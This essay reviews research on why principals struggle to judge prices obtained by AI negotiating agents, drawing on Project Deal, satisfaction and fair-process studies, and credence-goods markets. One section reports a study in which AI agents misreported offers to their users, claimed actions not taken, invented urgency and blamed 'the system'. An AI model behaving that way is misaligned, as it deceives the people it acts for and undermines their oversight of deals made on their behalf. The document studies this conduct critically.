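Suppose a lamp could sell for between $10 and $30, and a better agent gets $2.50 more for it, which is an eighth of the range and about the typical advantage in Project Deal. From the lowest exam score to the highest, the average rating rose by 5.26 points among students who knew the range and by 0.71 among those who knew nothing. An eighth of those increases is 0.66 and 0.09 points. Converted to the 1 to 7 scale that Anthropic used, this means an informed principal would rate the better agent's deal 0.39 points higher, and an uninformed one would rate it 0.05 points higher. Anthropic's survey was too small to be likely to detect even the larger difference.

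People know more about lamps than about a foreign exam, so most sellers probably fall between these two figures. The calculation also assumes that ratings rise evenly with price, but the students' ratings rose fastest around the middle of the range.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether it is reliable to judge an option either by itself or by comparison. For some attributes, judging it by itself may be better. Someone who owns one CD player and can't hear its distortion loses nothing by not knowing about a clearer one. But Ruth could spend an extra $15 whether or not she would have noticed it was missing, so comparison seems better for judging money.

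### Limits, targets and expectations

People who can't tell how good a price is will usually compare it with something, often a number they already had in mind. *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) found that negotiators who focused on their ideal price got better results than those who focused on the worst price they would accept, but were less satisfied. When the researchers reminded them afterwards of the worst price they would have accepted, they became more satisfied with the same deal.

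A skilled opponent can exploit this. *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, by Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, reports that asking a seller how an offer compares with her minimum makes her counteroffer better for the buyer and leaves her more satisfied.

Ruth gave her agent both kinds of number, a minimum of $70 and an asking price of $120. Sales at $80 and $95 are both above her minimum and below her asking price. She will be happier if she compares the price with her minimum, but she can't tell from either number alone whether the agent that got $80 was weak.

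Expectations and other people's results matter too, often more than the price. In one experiment in *What makes negotiators happy* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), 188 business students bargained in pairs over a used truck. The buyer could get another truck for $5,500, and the seller had another buyer willing to pay $3,500. Agreed prices ranged from $3,600 to $5,800, but price explained less than 1% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and about 6% of the variation in sellers'.

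The students' beliefs about how they had done compared with others in the same role explained far more, 23% for buyers and 17% for sellers, even though nobody had told them how the others had done. Buyers were also more satisfied when the price was better than they had predicted, but this made no clear difference to sellers.

People who are pleased with a deal may assume that they beat everyone else, so these figures don't prove that the comparison caused the satisfaction. An experiment with 354 students addressed this. After the bargaining and before the survey, the experimenter asked one pair, as if by mistake, to announce their price in front of the others. The announced price was about $5,500 in some groups and $4,500 in others. Buyers who heard the higher price had an average satisfaction score of 12.9, summed over two 11-point scales, compared with 11.8 for buyers who heard the lower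 one. Sellers showed the reverse, averaging 12.9 when they heard the lower price and 11.8 when they heard the higher one. Both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test, but any visible effect from one stranger's price is striking after up to 40 minutes of bargaining.

### One coin at $80

Novemsky and Schweitzer then held the price fixed and changed only what people learned afterwards. They asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some learned what a friend had paid another seller for a very similar coin, or the lowest price their own seller would have taken. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 9.

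| What the buyer learned | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.68 |
| The friend paid $100 | 7.31 |
| The friend paid $60 | 4.41 |
| The seller would have taken $70 | 4.73 |
| The seller would have taken $30 | 3.10 |

Buyers who learned that the seller would have accepted $70 had captured three quarters of the surplus, but they seem to have been less satisfied than buyers who knew nothing about the seller's minimum price (p = 0.083). They might have felt guilty about getting the larger share or regretted not saving another $10.

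A follow-up study with 155 students favours regret as the explanation. Buyers' satisfaction averaged 6.04 when the seller could not have gone lower, 5.36 when he would have taken $10 less, and 2.77 when he would have taken $50 less. In the last case the two sides had split the surplus equally. Buyers disliked this split, which many people would call fair, because they could see how much more they could have saved. A principal who learned the other side's limit could therefore rate the same deal as both perfectly fair and very disappointing.

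If evaluability explains why the friend's price mattered so much, that price should matter less to people who have another way to judge the coin. Novemsky and Schweitzer tested this with 202 airport passengers, some of whom read an expert's valuation of the coin. Without a valuation, people were 2.63 points more satisfied if the friend had paid more than they had, rather than less. The gap shrank to 1.61 points when the expert valued the coin at $120. When the expert valued it at $45, which meant people had overpaid, the gap was only 0.41 points and could easily have been chance.

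### Why negotiators think they did well

Negotiators could also judge a deal by how much of the surplus they won, but they tend to get this wrong. Richard Larrick and George Wu ran three studies for *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (2007), each with 156 to 266 business students. Students acting for a motorcycle manufacturer spent 45 minutes bargaining over the price of parts with students acting for a supplier. On average, they believed they had won between 56% and 72% of the surplus, according to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007). The true average was 50%, as it must be when two sides divide a fixed amount. Students still made this error in the third study, where they could earn money by estimating the other side's limit accurately.

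Medical Xpress gives the example of Joe, who would pay up to $1,900 for a used car. The seller would take as little as $1,500, and they settle on $1,700. Joe thinks this is close to the seller's limit. If he puts that limit at $1,650, he believes he captured $200 of a possible $250, or 80%, when he captured $200 of $400, or 50%.

Larrick and Wu explain the error by noting that bargaining corrects some wrong guesses but not others. Suppose Joe's seller would go as low as $1,500, and half of all buyers guess $1,400 while half guess $1,600, so that their average guess is right. Those who guessed $1,400 open with a low offer, are refused and learn that the true limit is higher. Those who guessed $1,600 offer more, which the seller is glad to discuss, so they never learn that he would have taken less. If the low guesses all rise to $1,500 and the high ones stay the same, the average guess becomes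 $1,550, and buyers as a group now underestimate how much there was to win.

This may also keep people from improving. Larrick and Wu point out in the Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?* that negotiators who always believe they claim 70% of the surplus will rarely examine their skills.

A principal who delegates doesn't get even this one-sided correction, because she makes no offers for anyone to refuse. If Ruth wrongly thinks buyers would pay $150 for her camera, she can go on thinking so and be disappointed by any agent. If she thinks they would pay at most $85, she will be delighted with $80. So delegating doesn't necessarily make people too pleased with their results on average, but it probably leaves them less informed than haggling would. They might also take the agreed price as a sign of what the buyer could afford, which would bring back the overconfidence. Larrick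 and Wu's students did their own bargaining, so their results don't show which of these happens when people delegate.

Negotiators sometimes get a clear sign that they could have done better. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) describes a 2002 study by Adam Galinsky and three colleagues in which people imagined making an offer for an Oriental rug. The shopkeeper either accepted at once or haggled first, but the final price was the same either way. People whose offer he accepted at once were significantly less satisfied, because his quick answer suggested that they could have paid less. Galinsky's team found the same pattern in a simulated negotiation, even when the people whose offers were accepted at once had done as well as the others or better.

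Some people don't mind having an offer accepted immediately. Kray and Gelfand asked 34 students to imagine agreeing on a salary of $50,000, either immediately or after 20 minutes of bargaining. Women were more relieved when the employer accepted immediately (5.33 on a 7-point scale) than after bargaining (4.00). Men were more relieved after bargaining, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is very small, and relief is not the same as satisfaction, but some people are evidently glad to avoid haggling, which is one reason to use an agent.

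Ruth doesn't get the sign. If her agent had offered the camera at $80 and the buyer had accepted immediately, she would have read the same message that evening as she did after several rounds of bargaining. She may therefore rely on whatever the agent tells her about the bargaining in place of a comparison.

### An agent that stays within its limits

Ruth's minimum price is the only standard she set for her agent. Like the average score in the exam study, it separates good results from bad ones. An agent that sells the camera for $71 meets the standard, and so does one that sells it to the same buyer for $109. The agent that got $80 could have got $30 more, but under Ruth's instructions that isn't a failure.

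A minimum is also a poor way to judge a sale because it reflects how much Ruth wants to keep the camera and is little guide to what buyers will pay. If she had been willing to take $20, the $80 sale would have given her a surplus of $60 rather than $10, and she might have thought her agent was brilliant, even though the other agent would still have got her $15 more.

Staying within the buyer's budget is no better a test of fairness. The agents in Microsoft's benchmark nearly always did so, but they gave away almost all of the surplus.

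Ruth could test her agent by raising her minimum to $90, so that an agent that could only get $80 would have to report that it had failed. But her minimum would then be higher than the lowest price she would accept. If the only interested buyer would pay at most $85, she would lose a sale she wanted.

### When people see all the results together

Project Deal is a difficult case for the theory that people overlook a poor result because they have nothing to compare it with. Anthropic let participants see the results of all four runs, much as Hsee let some students see both dictionaries, yet the participants' judgements hardly distinguished Opus from Haiku.

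Part of the answer may be that participants saw four sets of results but few pairs of prices for the same item. Only 44 items sold under both models in the mixed runs, accounting for 88 of the 364 deals in those runs, or about a quarter. All 44 belonged to people who had a different model in each mixed run, probably about half of the 69 participants. On average, each of them would have had only one or two such items.

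For the rest, a participant might have to compare selling a lamp in one run with buying a book in another. Seeing these together doesn't make either price easier to judge. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. Those who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Its intact pieces included the same 24, so they could easily see that it offered more. The sets of deals that Opus and Haiku produced were seldom so easy to compare, because each would usually contain something the other lacked.

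Participants also had a lot to compare. The average participant took part in about 23 deals across the four runs, whereas Hsee's students compared two products that differed in two ways. To work out which run had gone better on price, a participant would have had to match up the items, note each difference and add up the differences, which would have come to perhaps $14. Many people would not bother, particularly when they could just look for the run that got them what they most wanted.

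The price differences were small as well. In the coin experiment, the participant paid $80 for a coin and the friend paid either $20 more or $20 less, a difference of 25%. The typical advantage from having Opus was about half that, roughly an eighth of the average price.

The lack of labels explains less. Without labels, participants could hardly have blamed Haiku for a low price, but they could still see which price was lower. Hsee's students also did not know which dictionary was supposed to be better.

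The fact that three of the four markets were hypothetical is not a sufficient explanation either. Participants may have taken less care over deals that would probably never happen, but the coin, the dictionaries and the CD players were also imaginary, and people still reacted strongly to differences between them. At most, the hypothetical deals gave participants another reason not to work through a long list.

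These replies make the overall result much less surprising, but they don't cover the items that sold at two prices. Participants had two prices for the same belongings and could compare them without knowing the market, and the theory predicts that they would be less satisfied with the lower one. Anthropic's article gives average ratings for all deals together, so the many deals that had no counterpart could hide such a difference.

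Comparing the ratings for just those 44 items would be a fairer test. If sellers were clearly less satisfied when Haiku had sold the item for less, the difficulty was in comparing whole sets of deals. If they were equally satisfied at both prices, a lack of comparisons can't be the reason, which makes it more likely that they saw the difference and did not care about a few dollars.

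## How control, involvement and the agent's report shape judgements

Ruth has no second sale to compare with hers, but she knows a little about how her agent treated her. It asked what she wanted for the camera, kept to her minimum and sent a polite message in the evening. An agent could have done all of that whether it sold the camera for $95 or $71. People still tend to let such treatment affect how good they think a result is.

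### Judging a result by how it came about

People judge the same outcome more favourably when they think the process behind it was fair, which psychologists call the **fair process effect**. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) argue in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know* that people often know what they received but not what others received, so they struggle to tell whether their own share is fair. They then rely on the process instead, because they do know, for example, whether anybody asked for their opinion. The process affected people's judgements more when they did not know what another person had received.

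Similarly, students in Hsee's study couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, so they judged the dictionary by the condition of its cover. But the cover was at least part of what they were buying, whereas a polite interview may have no connection with the price an agent gets.

A later study by van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998) found that the process strongly affected people's judgements when outcomes were better or worse than they expected. The effect was weaker when people could compare their outcome with another person's, whether or not the two were equal. Ruth's asking price of $120 gives her an expectation, so the process would probably still sway her, but probably less if a neighbour told her his agent had sold the same camera for $95.

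Brockner and Wiesenfeld's (1996) *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* describes two kinds of influence that make a process seem fairer. **Process control** is how much people can say on their own behalf before a decision, and **decision control** is whether they have a say in the decision itself. Unsupervised delegation, as in Project Deal, gives a principal some process control but no decision control.

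People also consider a process fairer when it is consistent, uses accurate information and lets them correct mistakes, and when those in charge explain their decisions and treat people with respect. Ruth can't check most of this from one message. She can see that the agent was polite and gave reasons, but a language model can explain a badly negotiated sale politely as easily as a well negotiated one. So her impression of the process may have little to do with the bargaining that produced her $80.

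The effect of a fair procedure may be weaker when people think outside causes decided the result. In an experiment on court cases, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), in *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, found that a fairer procedure raised trust in judges among participants who gave external causes little blame or credit for the outcome. Among those who gave them more, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. If Ruth thinks she got $80 because the market for old cameras was slow, she may care less about how the agent behaved. However, trust in a judge is not the same as satisfaction with a verdict, and people who look for external causes may differ in other ways.

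### How a fair process can hide a worse result

Process and outcome interact in shaping how people react to a decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples, from laboratory tasks to layoffs, pay freezes and arbitration hearings. Most often, a good outcome mattered less to people when the process was fair, and a fair process mattered less when the outcome was good. People reacted especially badly when the process was unfair and the outcome was poor.

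In one experiment in the review, participants did clerical work for fair or unfair pay. The researcher also varied how validly their performance was measured and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Participants then had a chance to steal money, and they stole the most when unfair pay came with unfair procedures.

A simple formula describes the pattern, with outcome and process each set to 0 if bad and 1 if good:

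reaction = *a* + *b* × outcome + *c* × process − *d* × (outcome × process)

A better outcome improves the reaction by *b* if the process is unfair, but only by *b* − *d* if it is fair. With the made-up values *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the ratings on a 7-point scale are:

| | Worse result | Better result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfair process** | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Fair process** | 5 | 6 | 1 |

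In this example, a company that treats its customers well gets higher ratings for both its strong and its weak agents, but the gap between those ratings shrinks by two thirds. Detecting the smaller gap would take about nine times as many ratings, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

This could have happened in Project Deal. Everyone had the same interview and the same trading rules whichever model acted for them, so the process cannot have favoured Haiku over Opus. But if participants thought the process was fair, the difference in prices may have affected their ratings less than in a market they resented.

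Brockner and Wiesenfeld's evidence doesn't show how much a fair process weakens people's reactions to outcomes. They didn't calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to commitment to an employer. Many of the outcomes were also obvious, such as getting a job or losing a case. If people barely notice a difference of $2.50, a fair process can do little to weaken their reaction to it.

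Judgements also depend on what people are asked to rate. Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite earlier findings that satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while ratings of the institution responsible depend more on whether the process was fair. The 46% of Project Deal's participants who said they would pay for an agent like theirs may have been rating the service more than the prices.

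The pattern sometimes reversed when people judged themselves, and the outcome mattered more after a fair process. Someone who thinks her agent did everything properly might blame a low price on her own instructions, so she could notice the low price without holding it against the agent.

### Choosing control over a better result

If decision control makes a process seem fairer, people may want to keep it even when an agent would do better alone. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew exactly how much the others valued it. Players took turns proposing a swap, which either of the others could accept.

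Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, in random order. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three kinds, and players could ignore its help on any turn. Afterwards, players said which kind they would want if they played again.

| | What the AI did | Change in group surplus | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisor** | Recommended a move, which the player could change | +0.006 | 44.0% |
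| **Coach** | Commented on a move the player had drafted | +0.026 | 15.2% |
| **Delegate** | Made the move itself | +0.084 | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% wanted no AI. Groups without AI had averaged 0.537 on the surplus scale, where 1 is the most a group could have gained with full information. Only the delegate's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

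The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so they may have differed in ways other than the lack of help. The delegate's lead of 0.078 over the advisor doesn't have this problem because the same 81 groups played with both.

The delegate seems to have done better because players could not make its offers smaller. Players with the advisor altered 29.4% of the offers it drafted for them, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. An accepted trade created about 9% more surplus in delegate games than in advisor games. The advisor was also harder to use because the model took over ten seconds to answer and players had only a minute per turn.

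Zhu, Thain and colleagues describe a mismatch between what people prefer and what performs best. Players often gave control as the reason for their preference. One who liked the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

This doesn't show that they failed to notice which help had earned them more. Group results varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the results of two games vary independently and follow a bell curve, the chance that a group does better with the delegate than with the advisor is:

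P(delegate game better) = Φ(0.078 ÷ (0.21 × √2)) ≈ 60%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. About 40% of groups would therefore have seen a better result with the advisor. Players who read their own results perfectly would have favoured the delegate only modestly. The actual players chose the advisor more than twice as often, which suggests that something besides the results drove their choice.

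Choosing the advisor could also make sense for an individual, who could keep control while others delegate. In delegate games, players who never used the delegate for an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did (0.218 against 0.201, and 0.179 in games without AI). The first group may have been better traders to begin with, or they may have benefited from the offers that other people's delegates made.

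Nor had anyone told the players that the AI traded better than people usually did, so caution about handing over their moves was reasonable.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues asked people about their preference for the next game and their satisfaction with the deals already made. They chart the satisfaction answers but don't test whether these differed between the three kinds of help. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people value control, but weak evidence about whether control makes people more satisfied with a given price.

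### What an agent tells the person it works for

A principal who stays involved by consulting her agent along the way also learns about the bargaining from that agent. After the late-night visit to his door, Robb learned what had happened from Muse, which had arranged the sale.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same negotiations with and without a user whom the agent could consult. The researchers tested eight models on seven bargaining games, running each combination 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for 11,200 runs. Without a user, the agent received a written description of what its principal wanted. With a user, the agent had to ask what they wanted, could consult them privately during the bargaining and needed their consent to close a deal. The user could not see the messages between the agents.

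A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user in the main experiment, and no people took part. The results therefore show how agents treat someone who sends them messages, but not how a person would respond.

Pan and colleagues also tested users who were active only at the start, and passive users who replied to everything with a set phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".

| User | Change in the user's payout | Games with misconduct towards the user | Games with misconduct towards the other party |
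|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| **Passive** | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| **Active at the start** | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| **Active throughout** | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Active users got more money, and their agents bargained for longer, making five offers on average, compared with about three for agents without users. But most of the gain came from games about a single sum or price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent on the other side had no user to consult. If agents on both sides had users to consult, some of these gains would presumably cancel out, much as the price effects nearly did when both sides moved from Haiku to Opus. In two games where the players divided several kinds of goods, having a user made no clear difference to the payout.

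Misreporting was the most common misconduct towards users, occurring in 13.0% of games. Pan and colleagues counted an agent as misreporting if it told the user something that contradicted the messages between the agents, or left out an important alternative. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said that.

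Some agents claimed to have done things they had not done (3.3%) or invented reasons to hurry (2.5%). One told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

Agents also misrepresented their users to the other side. The share of games in which an agent presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand rose from 2.9% to 17.4% when a user was present. Pan and colleagues don't count this as misconduct, since it can be a legitimate tactic. But if a deal failed because of it, a user who had said she was flexible would not know why.

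Claude Haiku 4.5 mistreated its user in 50.0% of games, compared with 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The average of 14.3% gives each model equal weight, so it is not an estimate of how often customers of any particular service would be mistreated.

Haiku 4.5 was also the weaker model in Project Deal, where participants judged the deals from results that Anthropic showed them. An ordinary customer might have to rely partly on the agent's own account to judge whether a price was poor. In this respect, poor prices were easier to detect in Project Deal.

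Misreporting brought the agents no advantage, since its correlation with payout was only 0.03, and some cases may be plain errors. A false report misleads the person who acts on it, whether or not it was deliberate. The weak correlation also means that a principal can't take a good price as a sign that the agent's report was accurate.

Pan and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the misconduct in the transcripts. They checked it against one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations, and it scored 0.839 on a measure where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between models. When they repeated two of the games with other models as the user, the overall rates were similar.

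In a further test with four of the models, misconduct towards the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3% of games when agents no longer had to ask for consent. The moment when an agent presents a deal for approval therefore seems risky. Letting the simulated user read the agents' messages did not make the agents more accurate (13.9%), but that result does not show whether such records would help a person catch a false report.

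Ruth can check some of what her agent tells her. She will find out on Saturday whether the buyer pays $80. But if the agent also says that the buyer refused to go any higher, she can't check that, and she would need to know it to judge the price.

Such a remark could easily change how she feels about the sale. Buyers in Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin study were much happier with the same price when they learned that the seller could not have gone lower than when they learned that he would have taken far less. If Ruth believes a false claim that her buyer had reached his limit, she may be as pleased with $80 as if it were true. A survey of customers like her would then partly measure how reassuring the agents' reports were. A weak agent that sent reassuring reports could be rated as highly as a stronger one that admitted it might have got more.

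Pan and colleagues' simulated users did not rate their satisfaction, so the study can't show how often false reports have this effect. Real people may be more suspicious, or they may approve a deal without reading the report.

### Higher ratings at the same price

In Project Deal, a better agent changed prices without clearly changing how people rated their deals. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI system that hardly ever changed the price, but ratings rose.

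They recruited 344 people and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. The participants negotiated themselves, by text chat. In the control group, whatever they agreed was final.

In the other group, after the two sides had reached a deal, an AI system using GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately about what they wanted. It then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted. Yang and Nyarko call this system an information fiduciary, a third party that both sides can confide in because it may not use what they say against them. Once the price is settled, for example, a buyer can safely admit that she has a deadline. Had she admitted it earlier, the seller might have charged her more.

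The 319 participants who reached a deal and completed the survey rated it on 7-point scales:

| | Control | With the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| Agreement fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| Other side seems satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| Agreement clear and workable | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

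All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The increase in perceived fairness was four tenths of the typical spread in people's ratings (Hedges's *g* = 0.40).

The survey questions drew on research into **subjective value**, which is how people feel about a negotiation as distinct from what they earned from it. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) distinguished feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship with the other side. Even feelings about the terms can be only very loosely related to what people earned, as they were in Novemsky and Schweitzer's truck negotiation.

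It is harder to say whether the revised deals were objectively better. The AI kept the price the same in 73 of 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It mostly added details, such as when the buyer would pay (70 proposals) and who would handle the transfer and its fees (65). Few pairs had included anything besides the price in their own agreements.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs. Yang and Nyarko take this as a sign that the AI routinely found deals that left at least one side better off and neither worse off. Participants had some reason to choose carefully, because they could earn a bonus of up to $3 depending on how good the full agreement was for them. A firm transfer date can also be worth a lot to a business with an upcoming launch.

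However, the study did not measure how much the agreements were worth to each side. Acceptance shows that people thought the new terms were at least as good, but they may have misjudged them. For example, a payment deadline adds little if the buyer would have paid promptly anyway.

Earlier software for improving completed deals did use scored outcomes, and the results were less impressive. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals improved them. However, those pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, which the AI's users did not have to do.

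The fair process effect could also explain the higher ratings. The AI gave people a private interview and the power to refuse its proposal, so they had more process control and more decision control than the control group. Their satisfaction with the process rose almost as much as their satisfaction with the agreement. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, or being offered something presented as good for both sides, may explain part of the effect. The score for clarity barely changed, which suggests that participants didn't simply rate everything higher, but it was already above 6 and had little room to rise.

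The experiment shows that ratings of this kind can change. Its fairness scale also ran from less to more fair, so complaints from buyers and sellers could not cancel each other out the way they may have in Project Deal.

But this doesn't show that people care more about interviews than about money. The satisfaction gap of 0.74 points was about four times its standard error, so the standard error was roughly 0.19. A gap of 0.217 points, the estimate from Project Deal, would have been only 1.2 standard errors, probably too small to detect even in this larger survey.

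A researcher could separate the two explanations by having the AI interview every pair and then showing a revised proposal to only half of them. If both halves were equally satisfied, the interview would account for the higher ratings. If the pairs who saw a proposal were more satisfied, the new terms would be the more likely cause, though being offered a supposed improvement might please people even if it was worth nothing. To rule that out, the researcher would need to set in advance what each term was worth to each side.

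## Whether clients notice poor service from human experts and AI sellers

Long before AI agents existed, people relied on mechanics, doctors and estate agents whose work they could not judge. Economists have measured how some of these experts treat their customers, often by sending researchers to pose as customers. Their results are useful here, although most concern what experts do rather than what customers notice.

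### What kind of good a negotiated deal is

Economists sort goods by when a customer can judge their quality (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023, *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*). She can judge a **search good** before buying it, as with the colour of a coat. She can judge an **experience good**, such as a restaurant meal, by consuming it. She often can't judge a **credence good**, a term Darby and Karni coined in 1973, even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

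A customer may not know what she needs, and she may also be unable to check what she received. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways in which an expert can take advantage of this:

- **Overtreatment:** providing more than the customer needs, such as a new filter when cleaning the old one would do
- **Undertreatment:** providing too little to meet the customer's needs
- **Overcharging:** billing for more than the expert provided, such as a new filter when the mechanic only cleaned the old one

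Ruth's camera sale has features of each kind of good. She knows what her agent costs before she uses it. By Saturday she will know whether the buyer came and paid. But she can't find out whether another agent would have got $95, so the quality of the bargaining is a credence good, and an agent that stops bargaining too early is undertreating her.

The comparison with human experts isn't exact, because a mechanic generally knows whether the car needs the part. Ruth's agent had no information showing that the buyer would have paid $110, and a weak agent may be no better able than she is to detect that it has served her poorly. The research on experts is mostly about people who knew what the customer needed and had a reason to cheat. It may show how easily poor service persists when customers can't judge it, but it can't show how often AI agents bargain badly.

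### Estate agents selling their own homes

An estate agent who sells her own house knows as much about the market as when she sells a client's, but she keeps the whole price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used this difference in incentives to estimate what clients lose. Estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for observable differences between the homes.

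The likely reason is that an agent gains little by holding out for a higher price on a client's house. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn about $167 of that for another week and a half of work. She does better by persuading the client to accept an early offer and moving on to the next house.

Some of the 3.7% may have other causes. Agents might own houses that are nicer in ways the data don't record, and some clients would accept a slightly lower price to move sooner. The comparison is still unusually close to the one Ruth needs, because it estimates what she would get from an agent who tried harder.

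Levitt and Syverson compared sales and did not measure whether clients noticed poor service. According to figures cited by Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020), 89% of home sellers used an agent. The fact that people keep hiring agents does not show that they fail to notice poor service, because a seller may suspect that her agent settled too early and still expect to do worse alone.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports a simulation in which language models played both experts and customers. Experts had to solve the customer's problem but could choose the treatment and the price. They overcharged for small problems unless the researchers had given them a preference against inequality. Every customer still consulted an expert, which made sense because even with overcharging, customers could expect to end up better off than if they had stayed away. Repeat business is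 therefore poor evidence that customers have been fooled.

Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham describe inexperienced estate agents, who are a closer comparison to a weak AI agent. These agents have a large share of the United States market because it is easy to become an agent and commission rates are fixed. If sellers could easily recognise a better agent at the same commission, they would probably avoid beginners. Sellers may be unable to tell the difference, or they may choose a beginner who is a relative or because experienced agents are busy.

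### Taxi rides in Athens

Anyone with a map can check a taxi route, so overtreatment is easier to measure in taxis than in medicine. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), five researchers posing as passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens. They travelled in groups of three, each playing a different passenger. One only named the destination, in Greek. Another added, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the fare rules either.

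Most taxi drivers in *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) were honest with everybody. Drivers hardly ever took apparent locals on detours, and detours were about twice as long for the other two types of passenger. About 20% of the English speakers paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of the Greek speakers.

The passengers were working for the researchers, so this study did not measure detection by real customers either. It shows that drivers treated passengers differently depending on how much they seemed to know. Drivers have a lot of experience with tourists, and presumably expected strangers to the city not to notice a detour. But a tourist who notices may decide that €2 isn't worth an argument in a foreign language, and the driver loses no business by annoying someone he will probably never see again.

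The extra charges were small. In the 2011 version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, which covers 174 of these rides, hidden satellite loggers recorded an average trip of 12.9 km, of which 1 km was unnecessary. At the daytime rate of €0.66 per kilometre plus a €1.16 starting charge, the unnecessary kilometre accounted for 66 cents of a fare of about €9.67, or 7%. The typical price advantage in Project Deal was larger, at about an eighth of the average price. It was also harder to detect, because a taxi passenger could in principle have followed the route on a phone, but no similar tool shows the highest price a buyer would have accepted.

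### Computer repairs for insured customers

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, sent undercover customers to repair shops in Austria with identical computers that had the same broken memory module. Some customers asked for a receipt, and others said they needed one for their insurance. According to a University of Cologne press release, *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), 58 of the 61 shops fixed the computer. They charged an average of €70.17 when the customer didn't mention insurance and €128.68 when the customer did.

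Longer hours explained about 70% of the difference. The 27 shops that listed their working time on the invoice reported an average of 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 minutes for insured ones, for the same repair. In five cases shops did useless extra repairs for insured customers, who paid €200.58 on average.

An ordinary customer would have gone home with a working computer and a plausible bill, but this study, too, did not survey ordinary customers. The researchers instead asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more, and most chose the explanation that these customers worry less about costs because somebody else is paying. If the shops are right, insured customers pay more at least partly because they are indifferent to the price, and indifference may also explain the ratings in Project Deal.

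Appearing better informed may not protect a customer. In the 2023 study, Kerschbamer and his co-authors tested this in five German cities with laptops that had a loose memory module, which a technician only needs to push back into place. Some customers passed on a diagnosis from the internet. A correct diagnosis did not lower the price substantially, while an incorrect one raised it substantially. Since customers couldn't tell whether their diagnosis was right, they would have paid less on average by saying nothing. Stating a high price limit more than doubled the average bill, although the bill stayed well below the limit. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) reports that mentioning that another expert had already looked at the computer didn't help either.

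### An AI seller with books to promote

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment with AI sellers and asked customers what they had noticed. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and let each choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Everyone chose expecting to receive their book, but the researchers later had trouble delivering them and paid people the retail price instead.

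A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or whether it suited the reader. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

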